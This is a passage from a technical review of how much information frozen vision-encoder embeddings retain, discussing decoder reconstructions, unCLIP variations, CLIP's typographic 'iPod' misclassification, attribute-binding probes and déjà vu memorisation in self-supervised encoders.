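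Allakhverdov and colleagues found that SigLIP2 reconstructions were closer to the originals than SigLIP reconstructions at all four resolutions tested, measured with the embeddings of CLIP and of SigLIP2 itself. Using SigLIP2 as a measure might bias the result towards its own reconstructions, but the ranking was the same with CLIP. The researchers attribute the gap to SigLIP2's added training tasks. That seems likely, although SigLIP2 was also trained on text in many languages and SigLIP only on English. Kumar and colleagues had found near-copies with SigLIP too, so the gap must be one that four example pictures do not reveal.

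Their colour test is better evidence about a specific attribute. They swapped the red and blue channels of 1,024 photographs, encoded both versions, and looked for one matrix $Q$ that turns each original token into its swapped counterpart:

$$f^{*}_{k,l} = Q\,f_{k,l}, \qquad Q^\top Q = I, \qquad QQ = I$$

Here $f_{k,l}$ is the token at row $k$ and column $l$, and $f^{*}_{k,l}$ is the corresponding token from the swapped picture. The first condition makes $Q$ preserve lengths and angles. The second makes a double swap restore the original, as it does with pixels. Applying $Q$ to the tokens of new photographs and decoding the result gave reconstructions with red and blue exchanged, which looked almost the same as reconstructions of photographs with swapped pixels.

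The decoder had trained only on normally coloured photographs, so its prior would favour normal skin and skies. It drew the wrong colours anyway, which is strong evidence that the colours came from the tokens. Allakhverdov and colleagues got weaker evidence from a related test, in which they fitted another matrix that turns the tokens of greyscale pictures into those of coloured ones. The resulting colours were right for things such as grass, sky and skin, but those colours are predictable, so typical associations would also produce this result.

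### Representation autoencoders

In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) decoded frozen features for a different reason. Most image generators work in an autoencoder's compressed space, and the team wanted to replace the autoencoder's encoder with a pretrained one such as DINOv2. They trained decoders to reconstruct pictures from 256 tokens, with a loss that combines pixel error, similarity in a network's features and a realism score from a second network. The decoder trained on 73 million pictures in the text-rendering experiment was of this type.

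Their main score is rFID, the FID between a set of images and their reconstructions. For comparison, they used SD-VAE, Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, whose encoder was trained for reconstruction.

| Study | Frozen features | rFID (lower is better) | PSNR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | SD-VAE | 0.62 | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | SigLIP2 | 0.53 | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | DINOv2 | 0.49 | – |
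| Zheng and colleagues | MAE | 0.16 | – |
| Singh and colleagues | DINOv3, last layer | 0.60 | 18.9 |
| Singh and colleagues | DINOv3, 23 layers added | 0.18 | 27.0 |
| Du and colleagues | DINOv3, 23 layers averaged, new decoder | 0.42 | 27.5 |

All three pretrained encoders did better than SD-VAE, which is less surprising given that SD-VAE compresses a picture into 4,096 numbers, 48 times fewer than the tokens contain. MAE did best. It learns by filling in missing parts of pictures, so its training directly rewards visual detail. It was also the worst of the three at classification, with a linear probe accuracy of 68.0% compared with 84.5% for DINOv2, so probe accuracy is a poor guide to how much of a picture one can recover.

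An rFID, however, says little about individual pictures. It compares two whole collections, so shuffling the reconstructions among the originals would not change it at all. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares each reconstruction with its own original. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, it is

$$\text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{mean squared error})$$

In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), images reconstructed from DINOv3's last layer were realistic as a group but often wrong in detail. Their rFID was 0.60, slightly better than SD-VAE's, but their PSNR was 18.9, which corresponds to a typical error of about 29 brightness levels out of 255.

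Adding up the outputs of 23 layers reduced the typical error to about 11 levels. The sum has as many numbers as the last layer alone, so although an embedding's size roughly limits how much detail it can hold, it doesn't show how much it does hold. Linear probe accuracy barely changed (85.4% and 85.2%). The choice of layer matters here, as it did for SimCLR.

Reconstruction scores also depend on the decoder. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, averaged the same 23 layers and compared the standard decoder with one trained on averages of randomly chosen layers. The new decoder's PSNR was half a decibel higher, but its rFID rose from 0.18 to 0.42. Both decoders received identical features, so these differences come from the decoders, not the encoder.

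They also left single layers out of the average. Without one of the early layers, the standard decoder's PSNR fell by up to 3 decibels, equivalent to a doubling of its squared error. The new decoder's PSNR fell by less than 0.5 decibels. Most of the missing layer's detail was therefore recoverable from the remaining layers, but someone with only the standard decoder could have concluded that it was found nowhere else.

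### What one reconstruction leaves out

An accurate reconstruction of a held-out picture shows that its details can be recovered from the embedding. A decoder that always returns the same image for a given embedding can't show which attributes the embedding doesn't determine. It has to fill in each one, either with a blur or with a sharp guess, as Dosovitskiy and Brox's two decoders did.

The size of the error does limit how much can be open in total. For any decoder $D$ that returns one image,

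$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - D(h)\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(x \mid h)\big]$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(x \mid h)$ is the variance, added up over all colour values, among pictures that share the embedding $h$. If a decoder's typical error is 11 brightness levels, then samples from a perfect diffusion decoder would typically stay within about 11 levels of their average. That is in line with the near-copies that Kumar and colleagues saw, though they used a different encoder.

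But this limit is an average over the whole picture, and small objects contribute little to it. In a 256 by 256 pixel picture, a 10 by 10 pixel traffic light that changes from pure red to pure green adds about 0.001 to the mean squared error. The total error at a PSNR of 27 is about 0.002, so a reconstruction could show the light in the wrong colour and still have a typical score. Even if the colour is right, one image doesn't show whether the embedding specified it or the decoder happened to produce it.

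## unCLIP: apples labelled iPod and swapped colours

The best-known system that draws several pictures from one embedding is unCLIP, which OpenAI described in 2022 and used as the basis of its image generator DALL-E 2. unCLIP first turns a caption into a CLIP image embedding, and its decoder then turns that embedding into a picture. Researchers can study CLIP by skipping the first step and giving the decoder the embedding of an existing picture.

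Ramesh and colleagues write that variations of a picture "tell us what information was captured in the CLIP image embedding", since captured details stay fixed while others vary. In one of their examples, a clock in a surrealist painting appears in every variation while shapes and positions change. Two of their other results, one with an apple labelled "iPod" and one with objects that swap colours, are more interesting because they seem to reveal something about CLIP itself.

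### Starting from the original picture's noise

Unlike RCDM's samples, unCLIP's variations start from noise recovered from the original picture, and this changes what a fixed attribute can show. If the sampler adds no noise of its own, one can run its steps backwards from the clean picture $x_0$ to noise:

$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t+1}}\,\hat{x}_0(x_t) + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,h)$$

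This process, called DDIM inversion, produces $x_T$, which has 12,288 numbers for a 64 by 64 pixel picture, as many as the picture has colour values. Sampling forwards from $x_T$ with the same embedding returns the original picture, apart from small errors due to the finite number of steps. This would happen even if the embedding were blank during both inversion and sampling, so an accurate reconstruction is not evidence about CLIP.

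To get variations, Ramesh and colleagues add noise during sampling. The setting $\eta$ controls how much:

$$\sigma_t = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\alpha_t}}\,\sqrt{1-\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}$$

With $\eta = 1$, an ideal decoder and many small steps, the added noise removes nearly all influence of $x_T$, so the samples are practically equivalent to draws from fresh noise. When $\eta$ is between zero and one, both $x_T$ and the embedding affect the result.

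Suppose CLIP does not record which way a dog faces. Samples from fresh noise would face left about half the time. But if the original dog faces left and $\eta$ is small, the added noise is too weak to change the layout set by $x_T$, so every sample will face left. Someone who assumes that the embedding records whatever stays fixed across samples would wrongly conclude that it records the direction.

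Ramesh and colleagues do not report the value of $\eta$ used for their published variations, which they describe as perceptually centred on the original. Features that stay fixed across these variations may have been preserved by $x_T$, so they are weaker evidence about the embedding than the same agreement among RCDM samples. This problem does not affect the features that vary, since $x_T$ could only have helped to preserve them. A simple control would combine the $x_T$ of one picture with the embedding of another. Any attribute of the samples that matches the first picture and not the second could not be credited to the embedding.

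unCLIP's decoder produces images of 64 by 64 pixels, and two further diffusion models enlarge them to 1,024 by 1,024. These upsamplers receive the smaller image but not the embedding. Each pixel of the smaller image becomes a block of 256 pixels, so fine detail, such as the stitching on a collar or the pattern of an iris, comes from what the upsamplers have learned about typical images.

Zbinden's master's thesis, *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), avoids the problem with $x_T$ by sampling from fresh noise. Zbinden trained a smaller decoder on about 12 million images, using the 512-number embeddings of OpenAI's released CLIP ViT-B/32. When the decoder reconstructed twelve randomly chosen photographs, objects often appeared in the same positions as in the originals. The decoder had not trained on these photographs and received only their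 embeddings, so CLIP's single vector must carry some information about position.

Zbinden used strong guidance, equivalent to $\tau = 5$, so the positions in the samples may look more fixed than the embedding alone would make them. The positions still matched the originals more often than one would expect if the embedding contained no information about position, although Zbinden judged this by eye from one sample per picture.

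### Captions and guidance

The decoder could also get information about the image from a caption instead of the embedding. unCLIP's decoder is a modified version of GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model that generates images from text, and it keeps GLIDE's caption input. During training, Ramesh and colleagues removed the caption half the time and blanked the embedding 10% of the time. If they made these two choices independently, the decoder had only the embedding in 45% of training steps.

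Ramesh and colleagues say the variations depend on the embedding and the noise, but they don't state whether the caption input was blank. This matters for the apple, because a caption mentioning an apple would explain the result. It matters less for the swapped colours, since a caption could only have helped the decoder get them right. They had kept the caption input hoping it would help with such cases, but found that it helped little. Zbinden's decoder has no caption input.

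Ramesh and colleagues also compared how guidance affects the variety of pictures from unCLIP and GLIDE. For the prompt "A green vase filled with red roses sitting on top of table", stronger guidance made GLIDE's pictures more alike in camera angle, colour and size. unCLIP's pictures became more realistic but stayed varied. People who compared grids of 16 pictures per caption chose unCLIP as the more diverse 70.5% of the time, while the two models scored about the same on realism.

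This could give the impression that guidance is harmless when studying an encoder. But the comparison is about variety among pictures for one caption, and unCLIP turns a caption $y$ into many different embeddings. The total variance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x \mid y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(x \mid h,y) \mid y\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid h,y] \mid y\big)$$

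The variety in unCLIP's pictures combines the spread among pictures drawn from one embedding, averaged over embeddings, with the spread between embeddings. GLIDE has no intermediate embedding, so guidance can reduce all of its variety. When Ramesh and colleagues compared the two systems, they guided only the decoder in unCLIP, so embeddings for different camera angles still produce different camera angles, even if guidance makes the pictures from each one nearly identical. The interpretation based on which details stay fixed and which vary concerns the spread among pictures from one embedding, which the comparison with GLIDE did not measure.

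### An apple labelled "iPod"

The apple experiment uses a typographic attack, in which someone fools CLIP by putting a written word on an object. Ramesh and colleagues asked CLIP to choose among three labels for each of three pictures:

| Picture | Granny Smith | iPod | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain apple | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Apple labelled "iPod" | 0.02% | 99.98% | 0% |
| Apple labelled "pizza" | 94.33% | 0% | 5.66% |

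Given the embedding of the second picture, the decoder mostly drew apples and never an iPod.

CLIP's way of classifying explains how both results can be right. It has no list of classes. It embeds a caption for each label, measures the cosine similarity between each caption's vector $t_k$ and the image's vector $h$, and converts the similarities into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s\cos(h,t_k))}{\sum_j \exp(s\cos(h,t_j))}$$

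The multiplier $s$ makes small differences count for a lot. CLIP's training allows it to rise to 100. At that value, 99.98% against 0.02% requires a gap in cosine similarity of only

$$\frac{1}{100}\ln\frac{0.9998}{0.0002} \approx 0.085$$

So the picture's embedding may be almost as similar to the apple caption as to the iPod caption. The three probabilities also add up to 1, so they contain only two independent numbers, while the embedding has 1,024. The classifier's output therefore cannot include most of what the embedding records about the picture, but the decoder receives the whole embedding.

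CLIP's training also helps explain the classifier's answer. A web photo in which the word "iPod" is legible probably has a caption about iPods, so training an encoder to match photos to captions would favour giving the word a lot of weight. That weight can determine which of three captions scores highest without removing the apple from the embedding. The decoder, by contrast, has to draw a picture that would produce this embedding, and an apple with a label on it is the correct output.

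A classifier's confident error doesn't show that its encoder has lost the object, but the experiment is weaker evidence about this particular apple than it seems. The variations started from noise that Ramesh and colleagues had recovered from the photo of the apple, so at a low enough $\eta$ the decoder would have drawn an apple even from an embedding of an iPod. The researchers also don't report how many samples "never" is based on. Decoding the same embedding from a few hundred draws of fresh noise, with a blank caption, would remove both doubts.

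### Two objects that exchange colours

The second finding concerns binding, which means recording which attributes belong to which object. A red cube beside a blue sphere has the same colours and shapes as a blue cube beside a red sphere, so an encoder that recorded only a list of colours and shapes (a "bag of concepts") would give both scenes the same embedding.

Ramesh and colleagues noticed that unCLIP had more trouble than GLIDE with the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube". The error could have arisen while unCLIP was turning the caption into an embedding, so it was weak evidence about CLIP's image embeddings. The researchers therefore also decoded the embeddings of existing pictures. In two of their three examples, the reconstructions mixed up the colours of two objects, and in the third they did not reliably reproduce the objects' relative sizes. The researchers hypothesised that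 the CLIP embedding "does not explicitly bind attributes to objects".

The noise $x_T$ cannot have caused these errors, because if the samples started at recovered noise, it would have pulled the colours towards the right objects. The small size of the decoder's pictures is also an unlikely cause where the objects are large. The remaining explanations are that CLIP's embedding does not contain the pairing of colours with objects, as the fixed-or-varying reading implies, or that it does and the decoder failed to use it.

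Tests with captions seemed to support the first explanation. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) reports that CLIP recognised colours and shapes in simple rendered scenes but did no better than chance at matching each colour to its shape. But the apple example shows that comparing an image embedding with captions can hide much of what the embedding contains.

### Probes that recover the pairing

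Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested the image embeddings without captions. Using pictures of two objects, they trained one linear probe per type of object to predict that object's colour or surface from the frozen embedding. For example, the probe for cubes had to output "red" for a red cube beside a blue sphere, and "blue" if the colours were swapped.

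Koishigarina and colleagues used three synthetic datasets. Each CLEVR scene contains two different shapes, chosen from a cube, a sphere and a cylinder, and each shape has one of eight colours. PUG:SPAR shows pairs drawn from 32 animals. The animal on the left always has a blue or grass surface, and the one on the right always has a red or stone surface, so a probe could succeed by working out which side an animal is on. They built PUG:SPARE to remove this shortcut, with 12 animals, eight colours, four backgrounds and varied positions.

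The test set contained about a tenth of the two-object combinations, which were left out of training. For example, a brown cube with a blue sphere might be in the training set and a brown cube with a red cylinder in the test set. Every pairing of a colour and a shape, such as "brown cube", still appeared in training.

| Dataset | Pictures | Blind guess | Bag of concepts | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
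| CLEVR | 5,000 | 12.5% | 56% | 91% | 96% |
| PUG:SPAR | 19,840 | 25% | 50% | 97% | 99% |
| PUG:SPARE | 88,704 | 12.5% | 50% | 90% | 95% |

The last two columns give the probes' accuracy on test pictures for two of OpenAI's released CLIP models. Koishigarina and colleagues compare these figures with blind guessing, which is too easy a standard. Even if an embedding recorded only the two colours, and not which object had which, a probe could guess between two options. It would be right 50% of the time on the animal datasets and 56% on CLEVR, where both objects have the same colour one time in eight. The fair comparison for PUG:SPARE is therefore between 95% and 50%.

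When both colours are known, it takes one bit to specify which animal has which colour. A predictor that uses the ViT-L/14 embedding and errs 5% of the time leaves at most 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so the embedding contains at least 0.71 of that bit.

For their own bag-of-concepts control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained a CLIP-type image encoder from scratch to encode which colours were present but not which objects had them. Probes on its embeddings reached 66% on CLEVR, so a large embedding and a linear probe are not enough to produce 96%. Fine-tuning the encoder for the task, as an upper reference, gave 99%.

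The pairing became harder to recover in crowded scenes. Accuracy on CLEVR pictures fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% as the number rose towards ten. In a different test, a linear classifier had to detect whether a single red sphere was present among green spheres and red cubes, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to identify it. Its accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects, where guessing would score 50%.

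When Koishigarina and colleagues compared the same image embeddings with captions, CLIP chose the right caption over one with the attributes swapped only 50% to 56% of the time. They then trained one matrix to transform the text embeddings, leaving both encoders frozen, and accuracy on new combinations rose to between 94% and 97%. The image embeddings had not changed, so they must already have contained the pairing of attributes with objects, in a form that CLIP's own comparison with text did not use.

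Part of CLIP's poor record with captions comes from the way researchers score it. *Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) studied ColorSwap, a dataset of paired pictures and captions with exchanged colours. The usual score requires each picture to match its own caption better than the other caption, and each caption to match its own picture better than the other picture. The second condition often fails because one picture is closer to the words that both captions share. Removing that shared part raised the score of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 from 12.0% to 35.7%, without changing which caption matched each picture best. Coin flips would give 25%, so this model still has little access through captions to the pairing of colours with objects. A CLIP model of the same design, trained by the non-profit LAION, reached 56.3%.

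### Why probes and a decoder can disagree

That last difference is a reason not to assume that the two findings conflict. Ramesh and colleagues decoded embeddings from their own CLIP model, a larger ViT-H/16 trained differently, which none of these studies probed. Their examples are three pictures they chose for being difficult, while the probes used thousands of rendered scenes with plain backgrounds. Strictly speaking, both findings could be right, since OpenAI's released models may record a pairing that unCLIP's encoder drops.

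A larger difference is how the probe and the decoder learn. A probe for cubes learns a single task from pictures that deliberately vary the cubes' colours. A decoder learns from ordinary pictures, in which most objects have a typical colour and two objects rarely appear with their colours swapped, so it can do well by drawing carrots orange and grass green.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) documents this habit in text-to-image diffusion models. It uses their denoising error to test which description fits a picture. When a scene contained an orange carrot, a description that wrongly made the other object orange could produce a lower error than one that gave the carrot an atypical colour. With unnatural colours, the correct pairing produced the lower error. A decoder with similar habits could swap colours even when the embedding specifies them.

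The form in which CLIP stores the pairing probably makes matters worse. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that the embedding of a two-object scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object. If each object's vector were in turn the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, exchanging the colours would only reorder the terms and leave the total the same. The pairing has to lie in what remains:

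$$u_{\text{red cube}} = u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}} + r_{\text{red cube}}$$

Exchanging the colours of a red cube and a blue sphere then moves the embedding by

$$r_{\text{blue cube}} + r_{\text{red sphere}} - r_{\text{red cube}} - r_{\text{blue sphere}}$$

In PUG:SPARE scenes, separate attributes explained up to 71% of the variance in CLIP ViT-B/32's image embeddings, and whole objects explained up to 84%, so the unexplained part was small but not negligible. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the attribute vectors, probes' accuracy at identifying colours and animals separately fell from 94% to 5%, but their accuracy at identifying whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%.

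The remainders also don't follow a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its objects, then tested them on pairings missing from the training set. The predictions identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. Koishigarina and colleagues had found the same problem with their matrix. It scored 94.3% on a two-object test when every pairing had appeared in training, but 1.3% when the test used new pairings.

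This may explain unCLIP's errors. Learning how CLIP encodes a red cube does little to help a decoder recognise the code for a purple one, so it has to learn the pairings of colour and object mostly one at a time. A probe is trained on many examples of every pairing, whereas the web pictures used to train a decoder include many examples of some pairings and almost none of others. The pictures that best test binding tend to use the rare pairings.

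Linear probes can also miss information that an embedding contains. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured binding in bits, using scenes of 18 objects with various colours and shapes. They tested how much information about the pairings could be recovered from DINOv2's class token, beyond what follows from knowing which colours and shapes are present. Linear probes recovered 0.8% of it, probes that could multiply entries of the embedding together recovered 37.9%, and a deep network recovered 42.4%. Someone using only linear probes would have concluded that the class token is a bag of concepts, with almost no information about how colours and shapes are paired.

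A probe with access to all the patch tokens recovered 94.1%. Pooling into one vector therefore seems to lose much of the pairing in crowded scenes, or at least to make it unrecoverable by a deep network. This gives the original hypothesis some support for complex pictures, though the hypothesis fails for two objects. Huang and colleagues caution that a probe may find information the model itself never uses, and this applies to all of these studies.

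I think a decoder failure is the more likely of the two explanations for the swapped colours, at least in scenes with only two objects. The probes show that comparable CLIP models record which colour belongs to which object, and there are good reasons why this pairing would be hard for a decoder to learn. The swapped colours therefore don't show that the pairing is absent from the embedding, though "does not explicitly bind" may still be a fair description of an encoder whose code for a red cube has to be learned separately from its code for a blue one.

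### An experiment that would decide it

The deciding experiment has to use the same encoder and pictures for both the probe and the decoder. unCLIP's own encoder would be the best choice. The pictures could be rendered scenes of two objects without typical colours, such as painted blocks, each paired with a copy in which only the two objects' colours are swapped.

First, one would train linear and nonlinear probes on these embeddings and test them on new combinations of colours and objects. If the probes beat the bag-of-concepts score, the embedding contains information about which colour belongs to which object, regardless of what the decoder draws.

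Next, one would check whether the existing decoder makes any use of it, with the comparison of denoising errors that was missing from the face experiment of Yu and colleagues. For a picture $x$ and its twin $\tilde{x}$, the difference in error between the wrong embedding and the right one is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,f(\tilde{x}))\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,f(x))\rVert^2$$

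If $\Delta$ is reliably above zero, the decoder uses some of the difference between the two embeddings. The test can detect even a slight preference for the right colours, and it doesn't use guidance or recovered noise.

The last step would be to fine-tune the decoder on such scenes, keeping the encoder frozen, and sample from fresh noise with a blank caption. If the decoder can only guess, the colours in the samples should match the originals about half the time. If they match much more often on new combinations, the decoder caused the earlier swaps. Holding out some single pairings would also be useful, since the decoder should fail on those according to the results of Uselis and colleagues.

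Changing the encoder instead would be harder to interpret. *un²CLIP* (2025) describes fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder while keeping unCLIP's decoder frozen, which lowered the decoder's error and improved its reconstructions. The paper treats a lower error as a sign that the encoder captures more detail, but the error would also fall if the new encoder only rearranged detail that was already there into a form the old decoder could use.

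If the probes succeed and the fine-tuned decoder still swaps the colours, the embedding contains the pairing but this type of decoder cannot reproduce it. Ramesh and colleagues' hypothesis would gain real support only if strong nonlinear probes, trained on every pairing, also failed on their encoder.

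## Déjà vu: a patch of background that yields the hidden object

In the experiments so far, the attributes were visible in the encoder's input. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) encoded a patch of plain water from the background of a photograph, decoded the result with RCDM, and got a black swan. The full photograph contained a black swan outside the patch, and the encoder had trained on that photograph. When they repeated this with water from a photograph new to the encoder, they got a waterbird of the wrong kind.

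According to the fixed-or-varying reading, the embedding encodes a swan, yet the input contains no swan. Ordinary correlation could explain this, because photographs with water often show waterbirds. The encoder might also have memorised this photograph, so that its weights link this patch of water to this swan. Or the swan might come from the decoder, either through its prior or from training pictures it memorised.

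Self-supervised training can plausibly lead an encoder to memorise pictures. It trains the encoder to give similar vectors to two random crops of one photograph, and sometimes one crop contains only water and the other only a swan. The encoder can lower its loss on such pairs by learning that water goes with waterbirds in general, and lower it further by learning that this patch of water goes with this swan. Meehan and colleagues call the second kind of learning déjà vu memorisation. The encoder retains enough about one training picture that someone can recover part of it from another part, beyond what correlations in the data would allow.

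### A second encoder as the control

To separate memory from correlation, Meehan and colleagues divided ImageNet's training pictures into non-overlapping sets. Sets A and B came from the 456,567 pictures with bounding boxes, which are rectangles marking the labelled object. Set X consisted of 500,000 of the remaining pictures. They trained one encoder on A and another on B, with the same design and settings.

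For each test picture in A, they took the largest rectangle of background that did not overlap any bounding box, and skipped the picture if this crop was smaller than 100 by 100 pixels. They computed the crop's projector embedding with A's encoder and found the 100 pictures in X with the nearest projector embeddings. The most common label among these neighbours was the guess for the hidden object, and the guess counted as more confident the more the neighbours agreed. Then they did the same with B's encoder, which had not trained on the picture. There are four possible outcomes:

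| | B's encoder right | B's encoder wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A's encoder right** | correlated | memorised |
| **A's encoder wrong** | misrepresented | unassociated |

Both encoders can use any clue in the crop, such as a reflection or a typical shade of water. If the hidden object is a basketball and the crop shows a basketball player, both should identify it. The encoders differ systematically only in whether they trained on this picture. Meehan and colleagues also swapped the roles, testing pictures from B with A's encoder as the control, and averaged the two results.

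This label test doesn't use a diffusion decoder, so the decoder cannot cause any gap between the encoders. The test can still underestimate memorisation if B contains a near-copy of a picture in A, because both encoders can then memorise the pairing and the test will count it as correlation.

Meehan and colleagues added unannotated pictures from outside X when there weren't enough annotated ones to fill a training set. Some of the added pictures may have been in both encoders' training sets, but the researchers tested only annotated pictures, none of which were in both.

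### How much the encoders memorise

For VICReg, the guesses were right for nearly 95% of the 1% of pictures with the most confident guesses. Some of those crops may reveal the object to any encoder, so this figure alone does not measure memorisation. After 1,000 epochs, comparison with the control placed more than 15% of the tested pictures in the memorised group and fewer than 5% in the misrepresented group.

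The misrepresented group shows how large a part luck plays. If neither encoder has memorised a picture, a lucky guess by A's encoder alone is as likely as one by B's encoder alone. Meehan and colleagues therefore subtracted 5% from 15% and concluded that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training set. The correlated pictures count towards both encoders' accuracy, so this subtraction gives the difference in overall accuracy:

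$$\text{accuracy}_A - \text{accuracy}_B = \text{memorised} - \text{misrepresented}$$

Strictly, the 10% applies to pictures with enough background to test. Close-ups in which the object fills the frame could not take part.

The déjà vu score, the main summary figure, is the difference in accuracy on the most confident fifth of the pictures. This fifth differs between encoders, so the score reflects both how much an encoder has memorised and how well its confidence picks out the memorised pictures. With 300,000 training pictures, VICReg's score rose from under 10% after 250 epochs to over 30% after 1,000, the training length used in the original VICReg and SimCLR papers. The usual sign of overfitting, a linear probe's training accuracy minus its test accuracy, changed by only a few points over the same period.

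The training methods differed widely:

| Training method | Probe accuracy, backbone | Déjà vu score |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 55.2% | 33.2 |
| Barlow Twins | 54.4% | 30.5 |
| DINO | 55.7% | 14.5 |
| SimCLR | 54.1% | 10.0 |
| Supervised | 61.1% | 8.9 |
| BYOL | 59.4% | 8.0 |

BYOL, like DINO, trains a network to match a slowly changing copy of itself. SimCLR and Barlow Twins have almost the same backbone accuracy, but Barlow Twins has three times the déjà vu score, so a standard benchmark would not show which encoder had memorised more. The supervised encoder has a low score even though its training explicitly linked random crops, including crops of background, to the correct label, whereas VICReg never received a label.

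Meehan and colleagues could not explain these differences. VICReg's projector is much larger than SimCLR's, with three layers of 8,192 units compared with layers of 2,048 and 256. But size alone can't explain the differences, because the supervised encoder used the same projector as VICReg with a classification layer on top. The loss settings matter a great deal. Increasing the weight that VICReg puts on matching the two crops lowered the score considerably and hardly affected probe accuracy. This is surprising, since that term rewards the encoder for linking the water to the swan. The recommended weight of 25 is close to the worst value for memorisation.

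Larger networks memorised more. Fine-tuning VICReg to classify its own training pictures lowered its memorisation score at first, but the score began to rise after five epochs and was almost back to its original level after 20.

### Memory in the projector and the backbone

All the scores in the table come from projector embeddings. Meehan and colleagues repeated the test at each layer of VICReg's projector and found nearly all the memorisation in the last two layers and almost none at the backbone. But SimCLR's backbone showed about as much as its projector. Discarding the projector, as users normally do, therefore removes most of the effect for VICReg but not for SimCLR.

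The training loss can explain both this result and the apparently conflicting one in the RCDM study, where projector embeddings lost detail that backbone embeddings kept. The loss pushes the projector to give every crop of a picture the same vector. To do that, the projector has to remove what is particular to one crop, and it can also move the crop's vector towards the vectors of things elsewhere in the picture. Since the projector can't add information, the backbone's vector for the patch of water must already be distinctive enough to identify the photograph. The projector's weights then map that vector close to the vectors of other swans, so a nearest-neighbour search can find them.

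A backbone that scores near zero may therefore still have memorised something. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) measures memorisation in units, the individual outputs of a layer. Many units in self-supervised encoders responded strongly to particular training pictures, while units in supervised networks tended to respond to whole classes. Memorisation tended to increase with depth, but strongly memorising units appeared throughout the encoder, even in the first layers.

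### What the decoded images add

The label test can detect a memorised class but nothing finer. For that, Meehan and colleagues used RCDM, with an extra step between the crop and the decoder. RCDM needs a backbone embedding of the whole photograph, which the crop can't supply. They estimated it by finding the five pictures $x_1, \dots, x_5$ in X whose projector embeddings were nearest to the crop's, and averaging the backbone embeddings of those five:

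$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} f_{\text{backbone}}(x_j)$$

An RCDM trained on X then decoded $\bar{h}$.

The crop affects the image only by selecting five pictures out of 500,000. Everything else comes from those pictures and the decoder, so an attribute that stays fixed across samples may reflect what the five pictures share rather than what the crop's own embedding encodes. If all five show black swans, the samples will probably all show black swans. Suppose the backbone encodes a bird facing left as +1 and a bird facing right as −1. If three of the five face left, the average is 0.2, and the samples may well face both ways. This would show that the five pictures differ, but not whether the crop's own embedding encodes the direction.

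Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they all depend on the same five neighbours. An attribute with two equally likely values will match across all five by chance one time in 16, and it may then stay fixed in a thousand samples. Decoding the next five neighbours, or five from a different crop of the same background, would be a better check. The re-encoding check also loses its usual meaning, because there may be no natural picture whose embedding is $\bar{h}$.

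The RCDM did not train on A, so it can't have memorised the original photograph of the swan. It did train on X, which includes the five neighbours, and could reproduce details from those photographs. So a sharp, convincing swan in its output is not evidence that the encoder stored a sharp swan. The neighbours are better evidence because they are real photographs that one can inspect without a decoder.

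Two photographs of dams show the difference between correlation and memory. In the first, the background crop included part of a concrete structure, and both SimCLR encoders retrieved dams from X. In the second, the crop contained only water. The encoder that had trained on the photograph still retrieved dams, while the control retrieved other things found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines. Yellow garden spiders showed the same contrast. Of the ten crops that both encoders matched to spiders most confidently, seven showed the zigzag pattern that these spiders weave into their webs. Nearly all of the ten most memorised crops showed only a blurred background.

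Meehan and colleagues chose these pictures by a fixed rule, but from classes with strong memorisation, so the pictures illustrate the effect without showing how common it is.

ImageNet has a single class for European and American badgers, so its labels do not separate the two species. Given a background crop from two photographs of each species, VICReg retrieved badgers of the right species. Given crops of sky or water from photographs of aircraft carriers, it retrieved ships seen from the same side as the hidden one. If this holds generally, the encoder memorises more about an image than its class.

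The evidence for this is much weaker than for the labels. Meehan and colleagues chose the four examples by hand from the 40 most confident pictures in a class. If the retrieved species matched by luck half the time, about 20 of the 40 pictures would match, more than enough to supply those examples. The control encoder helps little because it did not even retrieve badgers consistently. A stronger test would label the species in all 40 pictures and compare the match rate with the rate for pairs of badger pictures drawn at random.

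### Testing released encoders

The two-encoder test requires training a second encoder on separate pictures, which is impossible for released encoders that were trained on all of ImageNet. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second encoder with a simpler model that estimates how well correlation alone can predict the hidden object.

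One version is a ResNet-50 classifier that learns to predict the object's label directly from background crops. The other uses an automatic tagger to list the things in a crop, such as "stove" and "kitchen", and combines the tags with a naive Bayes classifier:

$$P(t \mid \text{tags}) \;\propto\; P(t)\prod_k \frac{P(o_k \mid t)}{P(o_k)}$$

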